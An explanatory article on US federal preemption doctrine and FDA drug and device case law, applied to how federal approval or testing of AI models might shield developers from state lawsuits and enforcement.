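# Federal approval as a defence against state enforcement, and what it means for state AI safety laws

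## How federal law displaces state law

In United States law, federal preemption means that valid federal law displaces state law that conflicts with it or enters an area Congress has closed to states. Companies with federal approval often invoke this rule when a state sues them. Suppose an AI model passes a federal safety test and its developer releases it. The model later gives advice that injures several people in one state, and the state's attorney general (its chief legal officer) sues. The developer answers that the federal test settled whether the model was safe, so a state court has nothing left to decide.

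Whether that answer works depends mostly on what Congress wrote in the statute behind the test, if there is one, and surprisingly little on the test itself.

State lawyers constantly face preemption arguments, and *The Law of Preemption* (National Association of Attorneys General, 2020) ranks preemption among the most important legal doctrines for state attorneys general. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), a Congressional Research Service primer for legislators, sets out the usual positions on how much preemption is desirable. Supporters want one national rule, written by expert agencies. Opponents want states to be free to experiment and to answer to their own voters, and they value state lawsuits because these compensate injured people and reach conduct that no federal agency foresaw.

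### The Supremacy Clause

Preemption rests on the Supremacy Clause, a sentence in Article VI of the Constitution. The clause makes the Constitution, the federal laws made under it, and treaties "the supreme Law of the Land", and it requires state judges to follow them even if their own state's law conflicts. Justia's *Task of the Supreme Court Under the Clause* reproduces the text with commentary.

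The Supremacy Clause does not list test results, certificates or agency policy papers as supreme law. According to *An Introduction to Federal Preemption* (2017), a guide from the workers' legal advocacy group A Better Balance, the clause does not itself give the federal government any power. Only valid federal law displaces state law, and an executive order does so only if it is valid on some other ground.

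Courts treat an agency's regulations as law that can displace state law, provided that Congress gave the agency power to issue them. Justice Clarence Thomas questioned this in *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell* (2026), a U.S. Supreme Court case about weedkiller labels, in a separate opinion that no other justice joined. He wrote that Congress and the President make "Laws" by passing and signing bills, and that agency action is hard to fit under the word. He still accepted that a state should probably not force a company to do the opposite of what a binding federal rule requires.

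Congress is also limited in how it can displace state law, because it may regulate people and companies but may not give orders to states. The Court therefore held in 2018 that a preemption clause works only if it is best read as giving private parties a right or restricting them. For instance, the Airline Deregulation Act forbids states to make laws about air fares. Adkins and colleagues explain that the Court reads this as a federal right held by airlines, although Congress phrased it as an order to states.

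### Four kinds of preemption

Express preemption occurs when Congress includes a clause in a federal statute that bars specified state laws. For example, if Congress barred states from requiring any safety label on an AI model except the federal one, a state law requiring a second label would be preempted.

The fight in such cases is over how far the clause reaches, and small differences in wording matter a lot:

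- "Related to" is the broadest common phrase. It catches state laws that refer to the federal subject or have a real connection with it, though not laws with only a remote effect on it.
- "Covering" is narrower. The federal rule has to "substantially subsume" the subject of the state rule.
- "In addition to, or different than" bars extra state requirements even when a company could easily obey both sets.
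- Qualifiers can shrink any of these. Congress barred state laws related to truckers' services "with respect to the transportation of property", and the Court held in 2013 that those last words left alone a state claim about the storage and disposal of a towed car.

Courts can also infer preemption in three ways when Congress wrote no preemption clause or when its clause does not cover the state law in question.

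Under field preemption, federal law displaces state law because it occupies a whole subject and leaves no room for state rules. If Congress put one federal office in charge of every aspect of AI systems that run power grids, from design to staffing, a state staffing rule for those systems would be preempted even if it matched the federal rule word for word. Because this consequence is so drastic, the Supreme Court has refused to infer that Congress has occupied a field merely because federal regulation is long and detailed. State laws that apply to all businesses, such as antitrust laws, are also more likely to survive than state laws aimed at the federally regulated subject.

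Under impossibility preemption, federal law displaces a state rule when a company cannot obey both. If a federal rule required chatbot companies to delete conversations after 30 days and a state rule required them to keep conversations for a year, the federal rule would displace the state one. The Court calls this a "demanding" defence, but has made it easier to establish. A company counts as unable to obey both rules if it would first need a federal agency's "special permission and assistance" to obey the state rule, and a state cannot defeat the defence by arguing that the company could have stopped selling the product.

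Obstacle preemption displaces a state rule that would frustrate the purpose of a federal one. If a federal agency deliberately let developers choose among several testing methods to learn which worked best, a state rule requiring them all to use the same one might be displaced. This is the most contested kind of preemption, since a judge has to decide what the federal purpose was and how much interference is too much. The Court has warned against a "freewheeling judicial inquiry" into tension between state law and federal aims. Justice Thomas rejects the doctrine altogether, and Justice Neil Gorsuch joined him in 2020, but Adkins and colleagues describe this as a minority view.

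### What states use to police harm

States have a general authority, called the police power, to govern for health, safety and welfare. They use it to regulate companies through, for example, consumer protection statutes and licensing laws. Consumer protection statutes forbid unfair or deceptive business practices, and attorneys general sue under them for penalties and court orders. Licensing laws make state permission a condition of doing business. Private people can also sue companies under tort law, the mostly judge-made rules on compensation for injury. A common tort suit is the failure-to-warn claim, which alleges that a product injured someone because it lacked an adequate warning.

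All of these could apply to the AI developer. The attorney general could allege that it misled customers about the model's safety. A medical board could object that the model practises medicine without a licence, and injured users could sue for damages.

Courts often treat tort duties as state "requirements", even though no legislature wrote them, so a federal clause that bars state requirements will then bar tort suits too. They reason that a verdict that a label lacked a warning in effect requires the manufacturer to add the warning, just as a statute would. By the time of *Monsanto* both sides accepted this point. The wording of the federal clause can, however, determine whether injured people are able to sue. In 2002 the Court held that a boat safety statute barring any state "law or regulation" that differed from the federal one did not bar tort suits, partly because those words suggested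 enacted rules.

Federal law can block one kind of state regulation and leave others available. The Court noted in *Monsanto* that a state may ban a pesticide outright, although it may not require a different label for it.

### Savings clauses, floors and ceilings

A savings clause is a provision in a federal statute that preserves some state laws or lawsuits. The plainest ones provide that nothing in the statute displaces a given class of state laws, and courts apply them as written.

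Other savings clauses provide that complying with the federal rule does not relieve a company of liability under state law. Such a clause in a federal AI testing statute would not necessarily defeat a developer's preemption defence. The Court has used these clauses to read express preemption narrowly, but it held in 2000, in a case about airbags, that they put no "special burden" on a company that argues implied preemption. Congress has also written clauses that preserve existing "remedies" under state law. The Court read one of these to rule out field preemption but still let federal law displace state claims that conflicted with it.

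Many savings clauses make the federal rule a floor, which states may exceed, rather than a ceiling, which they may not. If a federal test required a model to refuse 95% of dangerous requests, a state could demand 99% if the test were a floor, but not if it were a ceiling. Congress can specify in the statute which one applies. If it doesn't, courts may look to the agency's stated reasons for the rule to decide whether it is a ceiling, as they did in the airbag case, which the manufacturer won.

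Even a ceiling leaves room for a parallel claim, a state claim that requires only what federal law already requires. Suppose federal law required AI developers to tell users about known dangerous defects, and a developer hid one. A state suit over the hidden defect would impose no new duty. The state's rule need not copy the federal wording, and it may add a remedy that federal law lacks, such as damages. It is harder to say how closely the two duties must match. Nearly any state duty parallels a federal one if both are described broadly enough ("warn people adequately"), but few do if the federal duty is to use one exact label. The justices divided over this in *Monsanto*.

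### The presumption against preemption

When a federal statute is unclear, courts use a rule of thumb that favours states. It comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Rice v. Santa Fe Elevator Corp* (1947), a case about a federal licence.

Warehousemen in Illinois stored grain under licences from the U.S. Secretary of Agriculture. In 1944 a customer, the Rice partnership, complained to the Illinois Commerce Commission that the warehousemen charged excessive rates, favoured some customers, kept unsafe elevators and operated without a state licence. The warehousemen sued in federal court to stop the commission from acting on the complaint and the Illinois attorney general from enforcing its orders. Justice William Douglas, writing for the Supreme Court, began by assuming that when Congress legislates in a field that states have traditionally occupied, their police powers survive unless displacing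 them was "the clear and manifest purpose of Congress".

Illinois lost most of the case anyway. The federal warehouse statute originally gave way to state law, but in 1931 Congress amended it so that the Secretary's authority over licence holders "shall be exclusive". The Court in *Rice* found this a clear enough sign that Congress meant to displace state law. It barred Illinois from regulating nine subjects, including rates, safety and state licensing, even though federal regulation of them was weaker. Illinois had been able to set rates, for example, while the Secretary could only suspend or revoke the licence of a warehouse whose rates were exorbitant. The state could still require approval of contracts with affiliates, contracts with other utilities, and new securities, because the federal statute did not cover them.

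Justice Felix Frankfurter dissented, objecting that the Court was halting the Illinois proceedings before anyone knew what Illinois would demand. He would have let the state keep every rule compatible with the Secretary's licensing power. His objection is serious, and it arises whenever a company sues to block a state rule that no one has yet applied.

The Court has since used the presumption unevenly, and in 2016 it dropped it for the large class of cases in which the federal statute has an express preemption clause. *Puerto Rico v. Franklin Cal. Tax-Free Trust* (2016) concerned a Puerto Rico law to restructure the debts of its public utilities. A clause in the federal Bankruptcy Code bars states from imposing such plans on creditors who do not consent, and the parties disputed whether Puerto Rico counted as a "State" under it. The Court held, by five votes to two, that it did. The majority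 wrote that courts should read an express preemption clause by its plain wording, without any presumption.

Lower courts disagree about whether the presumption against preemption applies to express clauses. By 2023 four federal appeals courts had stopped applying it to them, while the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, kept it for subjects that states have historically regulated. The Supreme Court's recent practice is consistent with the four courts' approach. In 2005 it wrote that if two readings of the federal pesticide clause were equally plausible, it had a duty to prefer the one that disfavoured preemption. But the majority in *Monsanto* interpreted the same clause in 2026 without mentioning the presumption. A state that sues an AI company therefore can't count on winning close cases if Congress has written an express clause.

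### Federal approvals and the defences built on them

"Federal approval" here means any federal decision or status that lets a product or firm operate. Approvals vary widely in how much the government reviews beforehand.

| Federal approval | What the government examines beforehand |
|---|---|
| Nuclear plant licence | The plant's safety, under strict rules for construction and operation |
| Premarket approval of a medical device | The device's safety and the wording of its label |
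| Pesticide registration since 1972 | Formula, test data, possible harms and the label |
| Generic drug approval | Whether the drug is equivalent to a brand-name drug already on the market |
| Pesticide registration under the original 1947 law | Very little; the government could not refuse to register a product |
| Car safety certification | Nothing; the manufacturer itself certifies that the car meets federal standards |

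Deeper review helps a company because it can point to a federal decision about the very danger at issue, so lawyers fight over how deep the review was. *Supreme Court split over Roundup cancer warning lawsuit* (Washington Examiner, 2026) reports that the plaintiff's counsel said at the *Monsanto* argument that the Food and Drug Administration gets "a lot more rigorous, upfront data" than the pesticide regulator does. The majority still treated the two agencies' approvals as equivalent. Federal law can also displace state law without deep review, as in the case of the grain warehouses.

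The AI developer's reply to the attorney general could mean any of three things, and each needs different proof.

A developer sued under state law could raise an approval defence, arguing that a federal agency examined its model and decided the point in dispute. The developer then has to show that the decision covered the danger in the lawsuit and that federal law makes the decision binding on states. If the agency only tested whether the model helps people make biological weapons, the developer has no obvious approval defence in a suit about medical advice.

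The defence could be a safe harbor, a rule that protects a company from liability if it meets stated conditions, even if no official has examined the product. The parties then argue over whether the company met the conditions and whether the safe harbor covers the state's claim.

The developer could instead argue that one federal agency has exclusive jurisdiction, meaning sole authority over a subject. The state would then be the wrong regulator however the model behaved, and the developer would not have to prove that the model was safe. The parties would dispute which matters fall within the subject. The warehousemen in *Rice* relied on this defence together with their licences, and it failed only on the three matters outside the federal statute.

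In each version, a statute or valid regulation displaces the state law. Monsanto relied on a clause that barred different state labelling requirements, and on regulations that obliged it to use the approved label. The Court stressed that the company did not rely on the "mere fact" that the government had registered its weedkiller. If the AI model's test was voluntary, and no statute or regulation gave the result legal force, passing it would not displace any state law.

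The developer could still show the result to the jury. Adkins and colleagues note that in many states, compliance with government standards is relevant evidence in a product liability case, and some courts treat it as proof that the product was not defective. But this is a rule of state law, so a state legislature can change it.

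## Drugs and medical devices: two kinds of FDA approval with opposite results

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell new medicines and many kinds of medical device in the United States, and it reviews new brand-name drugs and the riskiest devices closely. Yet patients injured by one of those devices usually cannot sue the manufacturer over the device's design or label, while patients injured by a brand-name drug usually can sue over its warnings.

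The results differ because Congress wrote an express preemption clause for medical devices in 1976 and has never written one for prescription drugs, not because of the depth of the FDA's review. Courts therefore decide the device cases mostly by reading the clause, and the drug cases mostly by asking whether the manufacturer could have obeyed both federal and state law.

### The clause for medical devices

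Before 1976, companies could sell a new medical device without federal permission, so some states regulated devices themselves. In 1970, California passed a law requiring companies to get the state's approval. The Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device, went on sale the same year. Users suffered infections, several died, and thousands of lawsuits followed. Congress responded with the Medical Device Amendments of 1976, which put the FDA in charge of device safety and reduced the states' role.

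The clause bars a state from imposing any requirement on a medical device that is "different from, or in addition to" a federal requirement for that device, if the state requirement concerns safety, effectiveness or anything else the federal one covers. A state can ask the FDA to exempt a stricter rule, but by 1995 the agency had granted only 22 exemptions, all for state rules on the sale of hearing aids.

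A clause worded like this displaces state law only if the federal government has imposed a requirement on the device. Whether it has depends mainly on how the device reached the market.

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Class III, the riskiest, includes replacement heart valves and pacemakers. A new Class III device ordinarily needs premarket approval. The manufacturer submits its studies, design, manufacturing methods and proposed label, and the FDA grants approval only if it finds a "reasonable assurance" that the device is safe and effective.

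Congress also let devices already on sale in 1976 stay on the market. To keep their manufacturers from monopolising it, Congress let in any new device that the FDA finds "substantially equivalent" to an older one. Lawyers call this route 510(k) clearance, after a section of the statute, and it is far more common than premarket approval. In 2005 the FDA cleared 3,148 devices and granted premarket approval to 32.

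### Light review: the pacemaker lead in *Lohr*

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Medtronic, Inc. v. Lohr* (1996) concerned a device with 510(k) clearance. In October 1982, Medtronic notified the FDA that it planned to sell a new pacemaker lead, the wire that carries electrical signals to the heart. The FDA cleared the lead the next month. Lora Lohr received one in 1987. Her pacemaker failed in 1990 and she needed emergency surgery. Her doctor thought a defect in the lead was the likely cause. She and her husband sued Medtronic in Florida, alleging that it had designed and made the lead carelessly and had not warned that the lead tended to fail.

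Medtronic argued that any tort suit imposes a state requirement and that the clause therefore barred all the Lohrs' claims. All nine justices let the design claim proceed. The FDA had only compared the lead with older ones, which might themselves be dangerous, and had never examined whether its design was safe. In its clearance letter, the FDA warned Medtronic that clearance did not "in any way denote official FDA approval" and that it would be misleading to suggest otherwise. The Court concluded that clearance had exempted the lead from premarket approval without requiring any particular design.

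The claims about manufacturing and warnings were harder because the FDA has rules on factories and labels that apply to almost every device. Five justices let these claims proceed too. They relied on an FDA regulation under which federal law overrides state requirements only if the FDA has set "specific requirements applicable to a particular device". General rules about clean factories and adequate labels did not meet that test. Justice John Paul Stevens contrasted them with a case in which the government had weighed the competing interests on a particular question and imposed its answer on manufacturers.

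The opinion also compared the FDA's average review times, which were 1,200 hours for premarket approval and 20 hours for 510(k) clearance. Courts have continued to cite the 20-hour figure, but it comes from testimony to Congress in 1987. *Federal Courts Erroneously Continue to Claim that FDA Only Spends 20 Hours* (Shapiro, 2015) reported that its author could find no newer figure and that the FDA had no documents to give him when he asked. The figure's age does not matter much to the Court's conclusion, which depended on what the FDA decides in a 510(k) review. A longer review could still establish that a device resembles an older one without finding that either is safe.

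### Full review: the catheter in *Riegel*

In 1996 a Medtronic balloon catheter ruptured inside Charles Riegel's coronary artery during heart surgery. He was put on life support and needed an emergency bypass. The catheter's label advised against using it in arteries like his and set a pressure limit of eight atmospheres, but his doctor had inflated it to 10. Riegel and his wife sued Medtronic under New York law over the catheter's design, label and manufacture.

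This catheter had premarket approval, which decided the case in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* (2008). The justices held 8–1 that the clause barred the suit. Premarket approval, Justice Antonin Scalia wrote, "is federal safety review". The FDA approves a specific design, label and manufacturing process, and the manufacturer must then follow them with almost no deviation. Each approved device therefore has its own federal requirements, which Lohr's lead had lacked. A New York verdict that the catheter should have been safer or carried another warning would have added to those requirements.

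Scalia also defended the result on policy grounds. The FDA weighs a device's benefits against its risks, and sometimes approves a very dangerous one because the alternatives are worse. It once authorised a heart pump for children although fewer than half of the patients survived. A jury "sees only the cost of a more dangerous design", he wrote, because the patients who benefited are not in court. This is a good argument against letting juries second-guess a trade-off that the FDA has considered, but it is weaker when the danger came to light only after approval.

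In her dissent, Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg quoted a former FDA chief counsel, who wrote in 1997 that even the most thorough regulation may miss problems with a critical device. Manufacturers must report later deaths and malfunctions to the FDA, and the agency can withdraw an approval, but neither step compensates an injured patient. Ginsburg also found it hard to believe that Congress meant to end patients' lawsuits. It passed the statute while more than 500 Dalkon Shield suits were pending, gave patients no federal right to compensation, and showed no sign that it wanted to take away their right under state law.

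Justice Stevens, who had written the main opinion in *Lohr*, agreed with her about the history. He still voted for Medtronic because he thought the word "requirement" covered tort duties, whether or not Congress had realized it. By 2008 the FDA had changed sides and supported Medtronic, but the majority wrote that the statute was clear enough to decide the case without the agency's view.

### What patients can still claim

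*Lohr* and *Riegel* both allow parallel claims, which are state-law claims based on a breach of a federal requirement. If the FDA approved a device on condition that the manufacturer weld its parts at 400 degrees, and the manufacturer welded them at 300, a patient hurt by the bad weld can sue for damages under state law. The state may also make the patient prove more than the breach, such as carelessness, since that only narrows the manufacturer's liability. The Riegels argued that their own suit was a parallel claim, but too late for the Court to consider it.

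Patients cannot get around *Riegel* by alleging that a company won its approval by deceiving the FDA. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Buckman Co. v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001) concerned bone screws that surgeons had put into patients' spines. After the FDA twice refused to clear the device for spinal surgery, the manufacturer and its consultant, Buckman, split it into plates and screws, renamed the parts and obtained clearance for use in arm and leg bones. One federal court eventually received some 2,300 suits over the screws, and in many of them patients argued that the product would not have reached the market without false statements to the agency.

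All nine justices ruled against the patients on this point. Chief Justice William Rehnquist's opinion relied on an implied conflict with federal law, not on the express clause. He reasoned that a company's dealings with a federal agency are governed by federal law from start to finish, so no presumption favours state law. The FDA can investigate fraud, seek civil penalties, seize products and pursue criminal charges, and it needs freedom to choose among these responses. Rehnquist predicted that companies facing fraud suits in 50 states would send the agency masses of documents it did not want. Some might not seek clearance for devices that doctors could lawfully use in other ways. He also cited a provision that reserves enforcement of the device statute to the federal government.

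The screws had only 510(k) clearance, so *Buckman* also limits suits over lightly reviewed products. Stevens, joined by Justice Clarence Thomas, agreed with the result on a narrower ground. He would have allowed a claim of fraud on the FDA if the agency itself had found the fraud and acted to take the product off the market, because a state court would not then have to guess what the agency would have done.

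The suits over Medtronic's Sprint Fidelis leads show how few state-law claims survive both *Riegel* and *Buckman*. The leads connected patients' hearts to implanted defibrillators, which shock an irregular heartbeat back to normal. The FDA approved them in June 2004 as a supplement to its 1993 approval of an earlier lead. Some of the leads fractured and gave patients needless shocks. Robert Hauser, a Minneapolis heart doctor, and his colleagues published a report that Sprint Fidelis leads fractured more often than other leads, and took their concerns to Medtronic and the FDA. Medtronic recalled the leads in October 2007. According to MPR News' *Judge dismisses suits against Medtronic* (2009), the fractures led to at least five deaths, and a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed about 1,200 combined cases in January 2009.

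The Eighth Circuit's *In re Medtronic, Inc., Sprint Fidelis Leads Products Liability Litigation* (2010) upheld the dismissal. The judges first rejected the argument that Medtronic had lost its defence by recalling the product. They then dealt with the main claims as follows:

- **Warnings.** The FDA had approved the label's wording, so a state duty to add warnings would have been an additional requirement. The patients replied that federal rules allowed Medtronic to add warnings voluntarily. The judges held that a state adds a requirement when it makes compulsory what federal law only permits.
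- **Late reports to the FDA.** Patients alleged that Medtronic had been slow to report failures, as federal rules required. The judges treated this as a private attempt to enforce the federal statute, which *Buckman* forbids.
- **Design.** The patients did not allege in any detail that the leads departed from the approved design, so they were attacking the FDA's decision to approve it.
- **Manufacturing.** Patients blamed unreliable spot welding, but they conceded that the FDA had doubtless authorised spot welding, and they named no specific requirement that Medtronic had broken.

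The manufacturing ruling creates a practical problem for patients because only the manufacturer and the FDA can see the detailed specifications for an approved device. A patient may be unable to identify the broken rule before the court orders the company to hand over documents. The majority admitted that this argument would have considerable force if one patient sued over one defective device. It refused to apply it to a suit alleging that every lead was too dangerous, especially as the patients had told the lower court that they did not need the documents. Judge Michael Melloy dissented on the manufacturing claim and would have allowed a limited search for them. Medtronic nevertheless agreed that same month to pay $268 million to settle Sprint Fidelis litigation.

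Other courts have left more room for state claims. The Fifth Circuit in 2011 and the Ninth Circuit in 2013 allowed patients to sue manufacturers that failed to report injuries to the FDA, reasoning that state law can require a manufacturer to warn through the agency. These claims depend on state law imposing that duty. In *Conklin v. Medtronic* (2018), the Arizona Supreme Court held that Arizona tort law imposed no duty to report to the FDA, which closed off the type of claim the Ninth Circuit had allowed under Arizona law. To preserve such claims, a state therefore needs a duty in its own law that does not depend on the federal one.

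State attorneys general may have somewhat more room than injured patients to sue device manufacturers. The FDA regulation that the justices used in *Lohr* exempts general state requirements aimed at unfair trade practices from preemption, if they are not limited to devices. In *Riegel* the Court declined to decide how much weight to give this exemption, and called the FDA's attempt to distinguish it from general tort duties "less than compelling". An attorney general who sues under an ordinary consumer protection statute can at least cite the exemption.

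### Drugs: who may change the label

Federal law on drugs resembles the law on Class III devices in most ways that matter to a manufacturer. The company must prove that a new drug is safe and effective, and the FDA approves the exact text of the label. But when Congress tightened drug approval in 1962, it added a savings clause under which state law gives way only to a "direct and positive conflict" with the federal statute. Drug companies have therefore had to show such a conflict to escape state law. The Supreme Court's four main decisions on such conflicts concern what a company may change on its label without the FDA's permission.

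#### Brand-name drugs: *Levine*

Diana Levine, a professional musician in Vermont, went to a clinic with a migraine in April 2000. A physician assistant tried to inject Phenergan, an anti-nausea drug made by Wyeth, directly into her vein. The drug reached an artery and caused gangrene, and doctors amputated her hand and then her forearm. Wyeth's label warned that the drug could cause gangrene if it entered an artery. It did not specifically warn against direct injection, although using a drip almost entirely removes the risk. Levine settled with the clinic and sued Wyeth. A jury awarded her $7.4 million, which the trial court reduced to reflect the settlement.

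In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the verdict by six votes to three. Wyeth argued that it could not have given a stronger warning without breaking federal law, because the FDA had told it to use the approved text. Justice Stevens rejected this argument, citing an FDA regulation. A manufacturer ordinarily needs approval before it changes a label, but the regulation lets it add or strengthen a warning as soon as it applies for approval. The FDA can reject the new wording afterwards.

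Wyeth replied that the regulation covered only newly acquired information. The Court answered that this can include a new analysis of old data, and that Levine had shown at least 20 earlier cases in which Phenergan led to gangrene and amputation. Wyeth had learned of the first in 1967 and could have analyzed the cases as they accumulated.

The Court held that a manufacturer could still win, but only with "clear evidence" that the FDA would have rejected the stronger warning. Wyeth had no such evidence. The Vermont courts had found that neither the company nor the agency gave more than "passing attention" to the danger of direct injection, so the FDA's approval of the label was not a decision against a stronger warning.

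The FDA also lets manufacturers of approved devices strengthen some warnings before it responds, as the majority noted in *Lohr*. The same freedom for drug manufacturers defeated Wyeth's defence, because a company that may add a warning can obey both federal and state rules, but it did not help the Sprint Fidelis patients, because their device claims fell under the express pre-emption clause.

Wyeth's other argument was that lawsuits like Levine's obstructed the purpose of federal drug law, which it said was to leave labelling decisions to experts. It relied on the preamble, or explanatory text, of a January 2006 FDA rule on the format of drug labels, in which the agency declared that state failure-to-warn suits threatened its role. The Court rejected this argument, as Ausness (2010) recounts in *The Impact of Wyeth v. Levine on FDA Regulation of Prescription Drugs*.

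The Court gave the preamble no weight, for reasons that would apply to many agency statements. Congress had not authorised the FDA to displace state drug law directly, and the preamble was an opinion about state law that lacked the force of a regulation. The Court therefore asked how thorough, consistent and persuasive the preamble was. This test matters more since *Loper Bright* (2024) ended the stronger deference that courts once gave agencies. The preamble failed on all three counts. The FDA had said when it proposed the rule in 2000 that the rule would not preempt state law, so states never had a chance to comment on the opposite position. The agency also gave no reasoned explanation for dropping its long-standing view that state lawsuits complement federal regulation. And the preamble contradicted the evidence of what Congress wanted, since Congress had let such suits continue for 70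 years and had written a preemption clause only for devices.

The dissenters, led by Justice Samuel Alito, thought Levine's injury was the physician assistant's fault. The assistant had given more than the recommended dose and kept injecting after Levine complained of pain. The jury had heard this evidence and still found that an adequate warning would have prevented the injury.

#### Generic drugs: *Mensing* and *Bartlett*

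Two years later the Court reached the opposite result for generic drugs, in *PLIVA, Inc. v. Mensing* (2011). Gladys Mensing and Julie Demahy had taken generic metoclopramide, a drug for digestive disorders, for several years and developed tardive dyskinesia, a severe disorder that causes involuntary movements. They argued that the manufacturers should have strengthened the label as evidence of the danger grew. Their cases never reached a jury.

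By five votes to four, the justices held that federal law displaced the patients' claims. A generic drug must carry the same label as the brand-name drug it copies, and the FDA told the Court that generic manufacturers could not use the regulation under which Wyeth could have changed its label. They could only ask the agency to arrange a change to the brand-name label. The agency argued that they had a federal duty to ask, and the patients argued that asking would have been enough to satisfy state law. Justice Thomas wrote for the majority that the test was whether a manufacturer could meet its state-law duty independently, and no generic manufacturer could change its label on its own.

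He conceded that the difference from *Levine* "makes little sense" from the patients' point of view. Both women's doctors had prescribed the brand-name drug, but their pharmacists had substituted the generic. If the pharmacists had dispensed the brand-name drug, both women could have sued its manufacturer under *Levine*. Justice Sonia Sotomayor pointed out in dissent that generics made up about three quarters of US prescriptions.

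The FDA could have removed this difference by changing its rules. In 2013 it proposed to let generic manufacturers strengthen warnings without waiting for approval, which would have exposed them to the same suits as Wyeth, but it withdrew the proposal in 2018. The highest courts of California and Massachusetts have provided a partial substitute by letting patients who took a generic sue the brand-name company that wrote the label, although Massachusetts requires proof of recklessness. Most other courts have refused to hold a company liable for a product it did not sell.

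*Mutual Pharmaceutical Co. v. Bartlett* (2013) extended *Mensing* from claims about a drug's label to claims about the drug itself. In 2004 a New Hampshire doctor prescribed a painkiller for Karen Bartlett's sore shoulder, and her pharmacist gave her the generic, sulindac. She developed toxic epidermal necrolysis, a reaction in which the skin dies. About 60% of her skin burned off or became an open wound. She spent months in a medically induced coma, had 12 eye operations and ended up nearly blind. A jury awarded her $21.06 million after finding sulindac unreasonably dangerous. Her claim about the label had failed before trial because her doctor admitted he had not read it.

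The Supreme Court overturned the award 5–4. Justice Alito read New Hampshire law as letting Mutual avoid liability by either making the drug safer or strengthening its warning. Federal law barred Mutual from changing the active ingredient and, under *Mensing*, from changing the label.

The appeals court had reasoned that Mutual could have complied with both federal and state law by no longer selling sulindac, since FDA approval allows a company to sell a drug but does not require it to. Alito rejected this argument because it would make impossibility preemption almost meaningless. Any company facing two contradictory rules could avoid breaking either by no longer selling its product, as the manufacturers in *Mensing* could have done. Justice Stephen Breyer wrote in dissent that Mutual could have complied by staying out of New Hampshire or by paying damages as a cost of doing business there.

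Alito's reasoning is hard to fault if impossibility preemption is to have any effect. But it turns a federal permission to sell into something close to a right to sell, even when a jury has found that the product does more harm than good. Federal law itself forbids the sale of a drug that is dangerous when used as its label directs, and the majority left open whether federal law would preempt a state claim that matched this prohibition.

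#### Proof that the FDA would have refused: *Albrecht*

After *Levine*, brand-name manufacturers needed clear evidence that the FDA would have rejected a stronger warning, but it was unclear what counted as clear evidence. The Supreme Court clarified this in *Merck Sharp & Dohme Corp. v. Albrecht* (2019). More than 500 patients had sued Merck over unusual thigh bone fractures they suffered after taking Fosamax, its drug for brittle bones. Merck had a better argument than Wyeth, because it had asked the FDA in 2008 to let it warn about "stress fractures", and the agency had refused in 2009. The patients replied that the FDA had objected only to the wording. Stress fractures are usually minor, and the patients argued that the agency would have accepted an accurate warning about serious breaks. The label gained such a warning in 2011.

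All nine justices agreed to send the case back to the lower courts without deciding who should win. Breyer's opinion, which five others joined, held that a judge, not a jury, must decide the question. The manufacturer has to show that it fully informed the FDA of the reasons for the warning that state law required, and that the FDA then told the company it would not approve that warning. The refusal must also come in a form with legal force, such as a formal rejection of a proposed label, so an informal remark by an official is not enough. In 2024 the Third Circuit again ruled for the patients, finding that the FDA's refusal letter did not clearly rule out a properly worded warning.

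Under *Albrecht*, the approval defence for brand-name drugs depends on a documented exchange with the FDA about the specific danger. This gives manufacturers a reason to report risks to the agency early, since one that does not cannot later claim that the agency would have forbidden a warning. Generic manufacturers have no comparable reason, because they win under *Mensing* whatever they tell the agency.

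### AI-enabled medical devices

The FDA regulates AI software as a medical device if its purpose is medical, such as marking possible tumours on a scan. The express clause therefore applies, and the route to market matters as much as it did for Lohr and Riegel. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Alshahrani, 2026) analysed the FDA's public list of AI devices, which contained 1,614 authorisations from 1995 to June 2026. Three quarters were in radiology. The table lists the paper's counts alongside the likely position of an injured patient.

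| Route | AI authorisations | What the FDA decides | State injury claims against the manufacturer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | 1,553 (96.2%) | The device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market | Usually survive, under *Lohr* |
| De Novo classification | 40 (2.5%) | A new kind of device with low or moderate risk may go on sale under controls for its type | Less settled; the controls may displace some claims |
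| Premarket approval | 21 (1.3%) | There is a reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective | Mostly barred, under *Riegel*, except parallel claims |

These figures count decisions, and some products appear several times because the FDA authorised successive versions. Alshahrani estimated that the list covers 1,195 distinct devices. The list grew by a record 335 authorisations in 2025 and another 181 in the first half of 2026.

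If AI software cleared by the FDA misses a tumour, its manufacturer will rarely be able to defeat a lawsuit by citing that clearance. The patient still has to prove under state law that the software was defective and that the error caused the harm, which may be difficult when nobody can fully inspect how the software reached its result.

Manufacturers could argue that 510(k) review has become more serious since 1982, and it does take longer than 20 hours might suggest. *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* reports a median of 134 days for 510(k) reviews of AI devices up to mid-2024, against 349 days for premarket approval. Both figures count calendar days, not hours of work, and the second rests on only four approvals. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) also lists performance testing among the things the agency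 compares. But the agency still compares the device with an older one, and in *Riegel* the Court described clearance as a qualification for an exemption from safety review. Lower courts have to follow that description until the Supreme Court changes it.

De Novo classification is harder to place. When the FDA admits a new kind of device this way, it creates a category with "special controls", which can include performance standards or required warnings. Later devices in the category can use 510(k) clearance but must meet the same controls. Alshahrani found that 22 of the 40 De Novo decisions had already led to a total of 181 later clearances. The FDA's *CDRH New* (2026) lists two more AI categories in 2026, one for software that measures features of medical images and one for software that sends alerts about heart conditions.

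A special control may be the kind of specific federal requirement that was missing in *Lohr*. In *Papike v. Tambrands* (1997), the Ninth Circuit held that the FDA's detailed warning rules for tampons displaced a claim for a different warning, even though tampons had no premarket approval. An AI manufacturer could make the same argument if the FDA had required, for example, a particular warning about false negatives. The argument would be much weaker if the control only required adequate testing. A court would compare the control with the state duty one claim at a time, so a manufacturer might defeat a claim about the label and still face one about the design.

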